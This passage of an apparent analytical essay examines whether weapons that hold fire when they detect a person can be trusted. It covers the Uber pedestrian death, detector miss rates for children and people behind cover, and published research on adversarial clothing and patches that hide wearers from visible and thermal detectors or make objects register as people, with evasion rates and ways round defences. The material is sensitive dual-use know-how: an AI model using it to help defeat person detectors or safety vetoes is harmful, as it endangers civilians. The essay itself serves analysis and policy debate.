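At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software detected an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation requiring very hard or very sudden braking. It then suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and calculated another path, without warning the operator. After that second, it was designed to brake as hard as Uber allowed only if this could still prevent the crash. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, without braking hard to soften the impact. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg, too late for most people to react.

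Uber told investigators that it added the delay because the experimental software might raise false alarms and make the car swerve or brake hard for no reason. That was a real danger, since other drivers had rear-ended Uber's test cars 25 times in 18 months. But the company accepted a greater risk to anyone really in the car's path in exchange for fewer false alarms, as a gun crew does when it sets a veto to interrupt less often.

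A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that removing the one-second delay alone would have done little for Herzberg. The four seconds of changing labels did more harm. The car was about 22 metres from her when the software recognised the emergency, and Uber limited how quickly the braking force could build up. Within that limit, the car would still have hit her at roughly 30 to 35 mph even if it had braked immediately. With the faster build-up that Uber introduced after the crash, it would have hit her at about 20 to 25 mph, which is much easier to survive.

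The car also had a simpler safeguard that might well have saved Herzberg's life. Volvo had equipped it with automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians and was independent of Uber's self-driving software. Uber had switched it off because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. With Volvo's system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed perfect sensors, but a British research centre also tested the same model on a track with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down a lot before hitting it.

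After the crash, Uber changed its software to remove the delay, keep an object's tracking history when its label changed, and allow for jaywalkers. It reran the sensor data through the new software and told the NTSB that the car would have identified Herzberg 88 metres away and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber ran this simulation itself on a case it already knew about, so the result shows that the fault could be fixed, but not how the new software would handle other unusual pedestrians. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms without the delay, though by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

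### The operator and the company

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road and the driving system. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards where she had put it. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up again one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and begin to respond, which would probably have been enough to prevent the crash or make it less severe.

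She bears much of the blame, but Uber had made one bored person the only protection against the failures it expected. It had cameras pointing at its operators, but supervisors told investigators that they rarely looked at the recordings. Less than five months before the crash, according to Fortune (2019), Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. A second operator would probably have noticed the television show. The unit also had no separate safety division or formal safety plan.

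The investigators listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing causes, along with Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly under the influence of drugs. They also cited research showing that people monitor machines less well when the machines rarely fail. Hawley makes the same complaint about Patriot crews. Uber's cars had been involved in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, but had not hit a pedestrian in any of them, so anyone judging the software by this record would have found little to worry about.

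### Recall and the confidence threshold

One crash can't show how often detectors miss people, and software from 2018 is old now. Researchers test detectors on thousands of images in which someone has already marked every person. A detector's recall is the share of those people it finds, and its miss rate is the share it doesn't, so a detector with 90% recall misses one person in ten.

Recall depends on the confidence threshold, here a score between 0 and 1 below which the software discards a report. Raising the threshold cuts false alarms but also discards reports of real people who appear small, blurred or half hidden.

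Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, tested eight detectors on 194,909 people in street images from 31 European cities. They counted a person as found if the detector drew a box that matched the marked one reasonably well. These are the miss rates for four of the detectors. F2DNet and Cascade R-CNN are specialised in pedestrians, while YOLOv12 recognises many kinds of object and comes in a small, fast version and a larger one:

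| Detector | Threshold 0 | Threshold 0.25 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | 1.2% | 5.6% | 8.1% | 10.8% |
| F2DNet | 3.6% | 11.4% | 20.1% | 39.5% |
| YOLOv12, large | 5.5% | 18.9% | 27.5% | 51.3% |
| YOLOv12, small | 5.9% | 19.8% | 31.3% | 62.0% |

At a threshold of 0.25, Cascade R-CNN's recall is close to the 95% assumed in the hypothetical example of 1,000 engagements. The small YOLOv12 model misses about one person in 17 at a threshold of 0 and more than three in five at 0.75. An officer who raises the threshold to get fewer interruptions can therefore make the detector miss many more people.

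Setting the threshold to 0 wouldn't work, because the software would report even its least confident guesses and a weapon with a veto might never fire. The published tables don't include false alarm rates, so they don't show which threshold would be the best compromise. The same score also means different things in different detectors, as the first and third rows show at 0.75. An army that replaced its detector but kept the old threshold could lose half its recall without noticing.

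### Behind a wall, or standing still

An average miss rate conceals large differences between people in different positions. Khoshkdahan and colleagues used markings of 17 points on each body, including the ankles, elbows and eyes, to compare people whose points were visible with people whose points were hidden. At a threshold of 0.25, hiding a point on the lower body raised the miss rate, averaged over the eight detectors, by 21.1 percentage points, compared with 12.2 for the upper body and 4.7 for the head.

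The detectors thus rely heavily on legs, which is a problem for a weapon because a person behind a parked car, a low wall or rubble may show only a head and shoulders. People tend to take cover behind such things when they hear shooting, which makes civilians harder for the veto to detect.

Posture mattered less, though the differences were consistent. The detectors missed people with their legs together, who were mostly standing still, 6.8 points more often than people who seemed to be walking. They missed people seen from the side 6.3 points more often than people seen from behind, and people with straight arms more often than people with bent arms. Some of this may be because people waiting at a kerb often stand in groups and hide one another, but the pattern remained when Khoshkdahan and colleagues looked only at people who appeared large in the picture.

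Canning's armed robot would have given its warnings by loudspeaker. A person who responds to a loudspeaker's order to halt by standing still with his arms at his sides is in two of the postures that detectors handled worst.

The test had no category for people lying down, whether asleep, wounded or sheltering, and its cameras were on cars, which have a very different view from a drone's. Suppose a drone hovers at 100 metres with a camera that records 3,840 pixels across and covers 200 metres of ground. A person lying stretched out is about 33 pixels long, and someone standing directly below, seen mainly as head and shoulders, is about 10 pixels wide. The European test excluded everyone less than 60 pixels tall. A zoom lens would make people larger but cover less ground, so the operator might miss somebody just outside the picture. Good results from a car therefore can't be carried over to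 a drone, even without smoke or rain.

### Thermal cameras and a traffic light

Thermal cameras seem well suited to darkness because people give off heat at night too. Ni, Kühnel and Jiang (2025), in *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction*, used eight of them for a traffic light that gives slow pedestrians more time to cross. They collected 11,196 images at an intersection, day and night in all four seasons. They labeled people with wheelchairs, crutches, walking frames, white canes and other aids or burdens, including dogs and luggage.

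The researchers trained a detector on 80% of the images and tested it on the rest. It scored 95.1% on average precision, which combines recall with the share of reports that are correct, across all thresholds. That score covers 12 categories, including cars, so it doesn't mean the detector found 95 of every 100 wheelchair users. The training and test images also came from the same intersection. On a stricter version of the measure, the detector scored 89.9% for objects that looked large and 71.5% for small ones. The researchers also warn that people with mobility aids are rare in the data, which makes it harder for a detector to learn to recognise them.

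The traffic light itself gave a more revealing result. It extends the green phase while the detector still reports someone with restricted mobility on the crossing. When one image without such a person was enough to end the extension, the person got sufficient time in only 13.4% of cases. When the system waited for two such images in a row, the figure rose to 77.2%, and with three it was 92.7%. (The system's own delays happen to give people some extra time. Including them, the first two figures are 32.3% and 95.4%.)

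A detector with good scores can fail this badly because it has to find the person in many images during a single crossing. Suppose it misses a person in one image out of ten, at random, and the crossing lasts for 27 images, or about ten seconds at this system's speed. It has only a 6% chance of finding the person in all 27 images, and about a 79% chance of never missing the person twice in a row. Real misses are less random, since whatever hides someone in one image will often hide him in the next, so waiting for another image helps less than this calculation suggests.

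The same arithmetic applies to a veto. If a gun may fire as soon as its detector finds no person in a single image, it will eventually fire during a gap in detection, at somebody it had registered a third of a second earlier. Its designers could extend the veto for several seconds after the last sighting, but this would delay some shots that would have been safe. Uber's software had a related defect. It kept detecting Herzberg but discarded what it had already recorded about her.

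Heat also does not always distinguish a person from the background, since pavement on a hot afternoon can be as warm as the people on it. Combining thermal and ordinary cameras can help, but *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) cites research by Kim and colleagues, who found that detectors using both perform poorly in new conditions because their thermal training data is unbalanced. For example, if nearly everyone in the training images is warmer than the background, a detector may learn to rely on warmth and miss a person on hot pavement whom the ordinary camera shows clearly.

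### Children, skin tone and night

Researchers looked for differences between groups of people before they looked at posture. A 2019 study by Brandao, cited by Khoshkdahan and colleagues, found that detectors missed children about 1.3 to 1.4 times as often as adults. The best known results are from *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023), which tested eight detectors on more than 8,000 images. King's College London's announcement of the paper, *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023), reported that accuracy was almost 20% higher for adults than for children, and that the detectors also did worse with darker-skinned people.

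Its journal version, published in 2025, also compared different weather and light. According to Khoshkdahan and colleagues, it found stronger biases at night and a miss rate 1.19% higher for women than for men. They point out that it used fewer than 5,000 labelled people from each collection of images, so the smaller differences are less certain than the one for children. Children's height may explain some of that difference, since a child takes up fewer pixels and a parked car hides more of a child's body.

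The result for children is the most serious one for a weapon. Almost any child near a target is a civilian, so a detector with good overall recall could still miss a disproportionate number of the people everyone agrees it should protect.

A machine can detect a person and still harm them, as Herzberg's case shows. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* tests the step after detection by checking whether general-purpose AI models driving a car yield equally to different pedestrians. Human drivers are known to yield differently according to race and gender, and the title reports that the models can inherit this bias. A test of a weapon's veto would likewise have to check both whether the detector found the person and whether the weapon held its fire.

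### What nobody outside can check

These experiments tested detectors that researchers can obtain, not carmakers' own software, which is kept secret. Jie Zhang, one of the researchers behind the 2023 tests, argued in GovTech's *Are driverless cars less effective at spotting kids and people of color?* that manufacturers usually build on the same open-source systems and so "are running into the same issues of bias". This is plausible, but nobody has measured it, and a car with radar and lidar may find people its cameras miss. Herzberg becomes visible in the forward camera's recording only about two seconds before the impact, more than three seconds after the radar detected her.

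Researchers who work on roads and rescue share many of their images, but the results of weapons tests mostly stay secret. A military detector might do better than road and rescue detectors if it has costlier sensors and training images from the places where it will operate, or worse if it has to work in smoke and rubble on a processor small enough for a cheap drone. We can't tell which from the road figures, or from a manufacturer's overall recall figure, unless the manufacturer also gives the threshold, the false alarms, and separate results for children, people behind cover and people on the ground.

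An army has a legitimate reason not to publish such a table. Outsiders could use it to judge whether to trust the veto, but if it showed that the detector misses most people behind a low wall, a saboteur would also learn how to approach the weapon.

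## Hiding from a machine that looks for people

Unlike Herzberg and the pedestrians in the street tests, eight US Marines tried to hide from a robot that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had trained to detect people. The robot failed to detect any of the Marines.

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon policy analyst, describes Marines testing a robot that detects people in his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*. DARPA's Squad X programme was developing software to warn infantry of anyone approaching. For six days, Marines walked around in front of the system to give it examples to learn from. On the seventh day, they played a game in which a Marine could win by touching the robot before it detected him, according to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*. The robot stood in the middle of a traffic circle, according to Business Insider's *Marines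 fooled a DARPA robot by hiding in a cardboard box* (2023).

Two Marines somersaulted for 300 metres, two more crept up under a cardboard box, and one walked disguised as a fir tree. The robot detected none of the eight Marines, though news reports describe the methods of only these five.

### A good story without figures

Scharre's source is Phil Root, who was deputy director of DARPA's Defense Sciences Office when the book came out. DARPA's *Squad X Improves Situational Awareness, Coordination for Dismounted Units* (2018) names him, then a lieutenant colonel, as manager of both parts of the programme. His account is more believable because he was describing a failure of his own project, though people tend to embellish stories like this when they retell them.

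The reports don't give the date of the test, the type of sensor, the number of false alarms or the system's success rate with Marines who simply walked up to it. That last figure matters most, because a detector that missed nearly everybody would probably have missed these Marines even without their tricks. Eight Marines is also a small sample. A system that caught 30% of such intruders would still miss eight in a row about 6% of the time if their approaches were independent, though those of the two men under one box were not.

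A DARPA spokesperson told Business Insider that this was an early prototype and that detection in the next experiment "exceeded expectations" in a much harder environment, but gave no numbers. DARPA's 2018 announcement describes a successful week of trials in California, in which Marines used robots to locate an enemy and fire a grenade before the enemy noticed them moving. The announcement gives no detection rates either, and it isn't clear how those trials relate to the game.

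### Why a somersault worked

The system had learned from examples of people walking. Software trained this way picks up whatever the examples have in common, which might be an upright outline or a pair of swinging legs, so it can fail to recognize a person who is upside down. Engineers call this problem distributional shift, which means that the software receives data unlike the data it was trained on.

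The disguises probably worked for different reasons. The somersaulting Marines were in full view, but their bodies made an unfamiliar shape. The box and the tree covered most of the body, leaving little for the camera to recognise as human. A human guard would still have caught them, because he knows that boxes don't move across roads on their own.

More training images could help the system detect a somersaulting person and perhaps one hidden by a box, but someone has to think of each trick before collecting images of it. Scharre told Task & Purpose that "there will always be these edge cases" and that people will keep inventing new ones. He also warned that the test doesn't show what AI could do in 2023, and it shows even less about AI in 2026. A current vision-language model might well flag a moving box as suspicious.

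Root explained to Scharre that a tank looks like a tank even when it moves, while a person looks different when walking, standing or holding a weapon. This favours a machines-only rule over a veto rule, because software can recognise machines more easily than people. It also suggests that a veto could fail even when nobody is trying to fool the software, because a refugee carrying a mattress on his back looks much like a Marine under a box.

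### Lowering the score for "person"

The Marines guessed what the software would fail to recognise, but an adversarial pattern is designed by computer. Someone with a copy of a person detector can show it pictures of a person wearing a pattern, calculate which small change to the pattern would lower the confidence score for "person", and make that change. Repeating this many times, over many simulated views, produces a pattern that still works when the wearer turns or the light changes. The finished pattern pushes the wearer's score below the threshold but doesn't hide the wearer from a human observer.

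Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, also interfere with the part of the detector that draws a box around each person and the part that removes duplicate boxes. They argue that the rest of the software can partly compensate for an attack that lowers only the score.

Researchers usually report the share of images in which the detector fails to find the wearer. They count a person as found only if the score passes a fairly high threshold, typically 0.6 or 0.7, and the box fits the person reasonably well. A weapon with a veto could use looser criteria. A box around half a person is enough reason to hold fire, and designers could lower the threshold if they accepted more false alarms. Published evasion rates may therefore overstate how often such a pattern would defeat a veto with looser criteria.

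### Printed patterns

*Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier uses of the method. In 2019, Thys and colleagues printed a pattern on a sheet of paper, and a detector stopped finding the person who held it. In 2020, Xu and colleagues put a pattern on a T-shirt and allowed for wrinkles in the cloth, but the shirt worked only from the front. Another group used clothing that year against YOLOv2, an early version of a widely used family of fast detectors.

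Detectors have improved since then at finding people, but not nearly as much at resisting these patterns. Yan and colleagues digitally added patterns to people in a standard set of photographs and compared the 2019 method with their own on old and newer detectors. They measured average precision and set each detector's score without a pattern at 100%:

| Detector | Score left by the 2019 method | Score left by the 2026 method |
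|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 5.7% | 0.9% |
| YOLOv5 | 13.4% | 6.2% |
| YOLOv8 | 16.2% | 7.4% |
| YOLOv9 | 15.8% | 7.0% |
| Faster R-CNN | 39.4% | 28.4% |

The seven-year-old method still removes most of YOLOv9's performance. Faster R-CNN, one of the oldest designs in the table, resisted best, so an army can't assume a newer detector will be harder to fool.

The tests on photographs favour the attacker, because a pattern pasted into an image never fades, creases or catches the sun. Yan and colleagues also had volunteers wear printed patterns in offices, corridors and cluttered places. They report high evasion rates, but they measured these only at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres, with the wearer facing the camera or turned by 30 degrees. They call 1.5 metres far range. An intruder that close can disable the camera by hand, so the result is little evidence that the patterns would get someone past a sentry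 gun.

### Patterns for thermal cameras

Printed patterns do not work against thermal cameras, which register heat rather than colour. Zhu and colleagues at Tsinghua University in Beijing showed in 2021 that a board with a heat pattern could defeat a thermal version of YOLOv3. In 2022 they made clothing that worked from several angles, but it looked strange and took seven people 15 days to make. Their 2026 clothing is easier to produce and looks ordinary to the eye.

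They tested it against YOLOv9, which they had trained further on thermal images of streets. Eight volunteers turned on the spot 3, 5 or 7 metres from the camera, indoors and outdoors, while wearing ordinary clothes, the computed pattern, or a version with the same elements in random places. These are the shares of images in which the detector missed them:

| Clothing | Missed indoors | Missed outdoors |
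|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.1% | 8.4% |
| Random arrangement | 26.5% | 23.0% |
| Computed arrangement | 80.1% | 76.9% |

The share of people the detector found indoors thus fell from about 93% to 20%. Even the random arrangement, which nobody had optimised, made the detector miss people three times as often. Ordinary clothing that happens to produce uneven warm and cool areas might have a similar but milder effect, which would make a veto less reliable even if no enemy were trying to defeat it.

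The clothing has limits. Evasion stayed above 78% from 3 to 8 metres, then fell quickly because the pattern became too small in the picture to influence the detector. Hot weather weakened the contrast. When standing volunteers crossed their arms, evasion dropped from 81% to 61%. Fog and five hours of wear made little difference.

A zoom lens would extend the eight-metre limit, since it would enlarge the pattern along with the person. But with a camera like the one in the experiment, an intruder who starts 100 metres away has to cover more than 90 metres before he gets the measured benefit. Until then, he depends on the detector's usual difficulty in detecting people who look small.

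### Keeping the detector secret

Attackers would rarely have a copy of the enemy's software. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) sets out a common assumption in this research, that the attacker knows one detector completely and the pattern then has to work against others.

 

Secrecy helps, but less than an army would like. Zhu and colleagues photographed people in the clothing they had computed for YOLOv9 and ran the images through detectors that had played no part in the design. They then made a second garment, computed against three detectors at once, and tested it on the same unfamiliar detectors:

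| Unfamiliar detector | Evasion, pattern from one detector | Evasion, pattern from three detectors |
|---|---|---|
| DINO | 18.6% | 57.3% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 31.1% | 59.7% |
| Mask R-CNN | 39.2% | 68.0% |
| YOLOv11 | 41.9% | 62.6% |
| YOLOv7 | 46.3% | 65.2% |
| YOLOv8 | 50.1% | 68.3% |

A pattern that has to fool three detectors is less likely to depend on a quirk of one. Cascade R-CNN missed the fewest people in the European street test, yet it missed the wearer of the second garment in about six images out of ten. Researchers can download all of these detectors. A pattern might transfer less well to a military detector trained on secret images, but if the detector's makers built it on a public design, as carmakers are thought to do, the enemy has a good starting point for designing a pattern.

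Yan and colleagues found that printed patterns also transfer between detectors. In their digital tests, the score fell below 45% of its original value for every combination of detectors, though their text and table are inconsistent about which detector in each pair was under attack.

### Defences and their price

Zhu and colleagues tested nine defences against the thermal pattern in simulated images. Some remove suspicious areas, some blur or simplify the image, and some add examples of the attack to the detector's training. The most effective was adversarial training, in which the detector is trained on people wearing such patterns. It reduced evasion from 86.4% to 75.1%. The least effective defence reduced evasion by less than four percentage points.

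Adversarial training might achieve more with more altered images, but the group used only one for every nine ordinary images. When they used a larger share in a closely related defence, the detector's average precision on ordinary people fell by more than 10%. That is a bad trade-off for a veto, because nearly everyone it has to protect will be wearing ordinary clothes, and they would be put in more danger in order to detect a few people in special clothes.

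The group also seems to have run these tests with a pattern it computed before adding the defences. An enemy who obtained the defended detector could compute a new pattern against it, so the modest gains may overstate how well the defences work. But a defender who captured one of the garments could train the detector on that exact pattern, which would probably work better against it than a general defence.

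### Two kinds of camera

Combining sensors seems like the obvious answer, because a pattern that works in visible light usually does nothing in heat. In May 2026 the Tsinghua group reported clothing that works in both. Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, filmed five volunteers with a phone and a thermal camera at distances of 2 to 15 metres, indoors and outdoors, from morning to nightfall. They compared ordinary clothes, a hand-held pattern from 2023 and their own clothing. Each figure is the share of images in which the detector missed the person:

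| Detector | Ordinary clothes | 2023 pattern | 2026 clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible camera only | 9.4% | 21.0% | 61.2% |
| Thermal camera only | 11.6% | 22.2% | 64.4% |
| Both, merged as images | 15.2% | 33.4% | 73.5% |
| Both, merged partway through the software | 19.6% | 33.3% | 76.5% |
| Both, merged after each has made its predictions | 15.3% | 27.6% | 79.2% |

The combined detectors did worse than either camera alone, even with ordinary clothes. The single-camera rows use YOLOv11 and the others use different software, so combining the cameras may not be what made the results worse. Still, adding a second camera and a program to merge the pictures doesn't guarantee safety.

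A simpler arrangement might do better, in which the two single-camera detectors run separately and the weapon holds fire if *either* reports a person. If the detectors fail independently, both miss the wearer in 0.612 × 0.644, or about 39%, of images. This rises to 61% if their failures overlap as much as possible and falls to 26% if they overlap as little as possible. All three rates are lower than the merged detectors' miss rates. With ordinary clothes and independent failures, the pair would miss only about 1% of people. These figures are calculated from the published rates, not measured, and assume that both rates come from the same images.

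Using two detectors causes more false alarms. If each blocks 2% of shots at empty scenes, the pair could block up to 4%. For a veto, that is a fairly small drawback given the improvement. The pairing follows a suggestion in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro, 2026) to treat disagreement between visible and thermal cameras as a warning sign.

An enemy can adapt to this arrangement too. In simulated images, patterns that Zhu and colleagues computed against one merged detector evaded the separate YOLOv11 detectors at most 1% of the time. When the group included those detectors in the calculation, evasion rose to 96%. Simulation overstates the attack's success, since average evasion against known detectors fell from 99.6% in simulation to 71% with real clothes. But after each of eight defences, evasion was still at least 70%.

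A sensor that doesn't rely on the label "person" might detect more of the people who evade a person detector. The radar in Uber's car registered Herzberg early, although the software never labelled her a pedestrian. A veto that stopped the weapon for any unexplained moving object would probably have stopped it for the box, the tree and the somersaulting Marines. A pattern on a coat wouldn't affect such a veto much. It would also stop the weapon for dogs and blowing rubbish, and would miss a wounded man lying still. None of the clothing experiments tested this kind of veto.

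### An approach lasts longer than one image

All these rates were measured on single images, but an intruder has to stay hidden for the whole approach. Dela Cruz and colleagues argue that this can make the published rates too high or too low. Software that tracks people over time may recover someone the detector briefly loses, but an attack that confuses the tracking can do lasting damage with only a few errors.

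Suppose a detector misses the wearer in 80% of images, at random, and takes three images a second for five seconds. What happens depends on how the owner uses the reports:

| Rule for the 15 images | Chance that the wearer goes unnoticed |
|---|---|
| One report is enough | 3.5% |
| Three reports in a row are necessary | 92% |

An owner might well require three reports in a row, so that a sentry system doesn't wake everyone when it mistakes a fox for a person. That choice would matter far more than any of the tested defences. Real misses tend to come in runs, so the wearer's chances under the one-report rule would be better than 3.5%.

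Extending a veto for several seconds after the last sighting helps with ordinary misses, and it would help here too. A weapon that checks a single image fails to detect the wearer 80% of the time. With a five-second extension, it would fire only if it failed to detect the wearer in all 15 images.

Groups are also harder to hide than individuals, because detecting any one person is enough to trigger the veto. If ten people wear such clothing and the detector misses each with a probability of 80%, it misses all ten in about 11% of images. This assumes that the misses are independent, but in practice the detector might miss everyone at once in hot weather or bad light.

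### Who would want to be invisible

Researchers normally assume that the person wearing the pattern is an adversary who wants to avoid detection. Soldiers and civilians alike have reason to hide from a weapon that targets people. But if a weapon fires at trucks and holds fire when it detects people, anyone who hides from it loses that protection. A civilian near such a weapon should want to be as conspicuous as possible, and so should a soldier who isn't involved with it.

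Hiding does pay for a saboteur who wants to reach the weapon without alerting a guard, and for someone slipping past a sentry post.

People who hide from one machine may also lose the protection of another. In *Hyperwar*, Scharre expects AI to make armies easier to find and so to put "a premium on camouflage, deception, and decoys". A soldier might wear thermal clothing to avoid surveillance drones, then be shot by a gun whose veto would have spared him if it had detected him. A weapon that looks for raised hands as a sign of surrender would also have to detect him first. He might have to take off the clothing to surrender, and he might not know that.

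In a more serious case, a provocateur who wants civilians to die makes other people undetectable by getting them to wear such clothes near a permitted target. The wearers wouldn't need to know what the clothes do, since the thermal clothing looks ordinary. It kept most of its effect for five hours. Clothing that the wearer can switch on, which Dela Cruz and colleagues describe as a recent development, would be harder to find by testing people beforehand.

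This danger is still hypothetical. A search found no experiment with people who did not know what they were wearing, and the published tests used small numbers of volunteers at short range. The adversary would have to know roughly what detector the weapon uses, hide everyone near the target from it and keep them hidden until the shot. It would usually be easier to rely on darkness, a low wall or a crowd of children, whom detectors already miss more often.

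The owner can prepare for it at little cost by storing the raw video as well as the detector's reports. The thermal video would show the pattern on the victims' clothes, and investigators could run the footage through other detectors to check whether the pattern caused the failure.

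## Using the prohibition as protection: disguise, human shields and walking up to the weapon

Clothing that hides people defeats a veto. An enemy can also exploit a veto that works. To protect his truck from a weapon that must spare people, he can make the truck register as a person or stand a real person next to it. He can also walk up to the weapon and disable it, knowing that it is forbidden to shoot him.

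Disguises and shields do nothing against a weapon with only a machines-only rule, but walking up works against both kinds of rule.

### Making a detector report a person

The simplest disguise is a dummy or a life-size photograph of a person. Detectors learn what people look like from pictures, so a good picture may well fool them.

A computed pattern can have the same effect without looking like a person to a human observer. In *ShapeShifter*, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) printed an altered stop sign that the detector Faster R-CNN reported as a person. They photographed it indoors from 15 positions, between 1.5 and 12 metres away, and the detector reported a person in 13 of the photographs, counting any score of at least 0.3. Based on their scores, the software's default threshold of 0.5 would reduce that to nine.

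They also filmed the sign from a car driving slowly towards it in a parking lot. The detector detected a person in 190 of 405 frames, a stop sign in one, and nothing in the other 214. It recognised an ordinary stop sign beside the test sign in every frame.

A 47% success rate is enough to trigger a veto, although it would be poor for someone trying to stay hidden. A veto that lasts several seconds after each sighting protects people the detector briefly loses, but it also makes bad disguises more effective. At three images a second, a disguise that works at random in one image out of five has about a 96% chance of working at least once in five seconds.

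Chen and colleagues had a complete copy of the detector, which an enemy normally wouldn't have. When they ran the photographs through eight models, four still found a stop sign in at least 11 of the 15 pictures. But they counted whether the models missed the stop sign, not whether they detected a person, so the test provides little evidence of how well a false person would fool software the attacker had no copy of.

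Later work suggests that secrecy protects less than it did in 2018. In *PHANTOM*, Shuvo and Hossain (2025) placed flat images on a simulated road. From a car's viewpoint, the images looked like a solid vehicle. They were designed using one old detector but fooled four others, mostly within eight metres. Rain weakened the effect. The images showed vehicles, not people, and worked only from a particular height and direction, which an attacker can estimate for a car in a lane but hardly for a drone. Shuvo and Hossain also mention earlier experiments in which projected images fooled driving software only at night.

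A second sensor may not expose the fake. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) added a false pedestrian to both the camera images and the matching lidar data in 200 recorded street scenes, and the software accepted it in 166 of them. However, they edited the recordings directly, so they did not test the hard part of a real attack, which is deceiving two sensors at the same place and almost the same moment.

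The false pedestrians that the software accepted also passed narrowly, with a median score of 0.56 against a threshold of 0.5. Raising the threshold to 0.56 would have rejected about half of them, but in the European street tests higher thresholds made detectors miss many more real people.

Mirrors can deceive lidar without any electronics. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) reports real-world experiments in which mirrors made lidar register obstacles that weren't there or miss real ones. The false obstacles didn't imitate people, but they could trigger a broader veto that stops the weapon for any unexplained object, the kind that would have caught the somersaulting Marines.

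Researchers have less evidence that a system can be made to detect people who aren't there than that it can be made to miss real people. The printed sign test is old, and the newer tests were simulations or used objects other than people. None involved a weapon, but an enemy could still try using mannequins without better evidence.

### What disguises do to trust in the veto

In the invented example of 1,000 engagements, the weapon whose detector finds 95% of people holds fire an average of 66.5 times, and 47.5 of those decisions (71%) are correct.

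Suppose the enemy now disguises 200 of the 950 person-free targets, and the disguise works 80% of the time. This adds 160 false holds, and the 750 undisguised targets add another 15 at the detector's 2% false alarm rate. (For simplicity, this assumes that a failed disguise causes no alarm.) The weapon still holds fire for 47.5 people, but these are now only 21% of its 222.5 holds.

The owner could respond by raising the confidence threshold. In the third column below, suppose this halves both the disguise's success rate and the rate of ordinary false alarms, but also cuts the detection of real people to 75%. In the last column, the owner switches the veto off.

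| Outcome (invented figures, averages) | No disguises | Disguises | Disguises, higher threshold | Disguises, veto off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person present, weapon holds fire | 47.5 | 47.5 | 37.5 | 0 |
| Person present, weapon fires | 2.5 | 2.5 | 12.5 | 50 |
| Nobody present, weapon holds fire | 19 | 175 | 87.5 | 0 |
| Nobody present, weapon fires | 931 | 775 | 862.5 | 950 |
| Share of holds that are correct | 71% | 21% | 30% | None |

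The disguises haven't made the detector any worse at finding people, but nearly four out of five times that the weapon refuses to fire, nobody is there. A crew member would find it hard to believe that the detector is no worse, and some of the trucks the weapon refuses to hit may be carrying the shells being fired at him.

With the higher threshold, the crew gets 87.5 more shots at targets with nobody near them, and the weapon fires ten more times with a person present. That is about nine extra shots at such targets for each additional person endangered, compared with fewer than four when the veto is off. The higher threshold doesn't restore much trust, because 70% of the holds are still mistakes.

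The owner's wish to loosen the rule may also have some legal support. Each hold now has about a one in five chance of protecting somebody. If the target is a rocket launcher that is firing on a town, the law might allow the attack even if a civilian were certain to die, so he can fairly complain that the veto is stricter than the law. But the law calls for someone to weigh the civilian's life against the launcher, and if he simply loosens the veto, the weapon fires without anyone doing so.

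He might instead teach the software to recognise disguises. Dummies don't move, so it could classify any figure that stays still for a minute as a dummy. It would then also misclassify a wounded man, someone asleep, and a family told to stand still. If it ruled out figures without much body heat, it might miss people in thick winter coats. Any filter he chooses will remove protection from the real people who most resemble dummies.

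*Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (Lieber Institute, 2024), by the legal researcher Jonathan Kwik, lists making opponents lose faith in their own system as one reason to use such tricks. Disguises can do this even when they protect little. If the weapon's owner keeps the veto strict, the enemy saves some trucks. If the owner loosens it and the weapon kills civilians, the enemy gets a scandal. If the owner withdraws the weapon, the enemy no longer has to face it.

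### Real people beside the target

The law of war forbids a party to use civilians to shield its military objectives from attack. If it does so anyway, the attacker still has all its own duties, including counting the expected deaths of the shields. As Kwik (2024) points out in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, the attacker may not justify an attack that would cause excessive harm by blaming the enemy.

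Bosnian Serb forces used shields in this way in May 1995, after NATO aircraft bombed an ammunition depot near Pale. They seized more than 200 UN peacekeepers and observers and handcuffed some of them at places that NATO might bomb next. The law protects peacekeepers as civilians while they stay out of the fighting. NATO stopped its air strikes, and Bosnian Serb forces released the hostages over the following weeks. In 2016 a UN tribunal convicted the Bosnian Serb leader, Radovan Karadžić, of taking hostages.

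Some human shields are volunteers. In 2003, foreign activists stayed at Iraqi power stations and water plants, hoping to prevent US air strikes there. Some lawyers think a volunteer who deliberately protects a military target is taking a direct part in the fighting and so loses his protection from attack. Under the ICRC's guidance, he loses it if he physically blocks soldiers, for example on a bridge, but not if he merely relies on the attacker's duty to spare him.

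Under all these views, a shield makes an attack harder to justify without necessarily forbidding it. A strict veto, which stops the weapon whenever it detects anyone in the danger area, has a much simpler effect:

| Beside a rocket launcher | Law of war | Strict veto |
|---|---|---|
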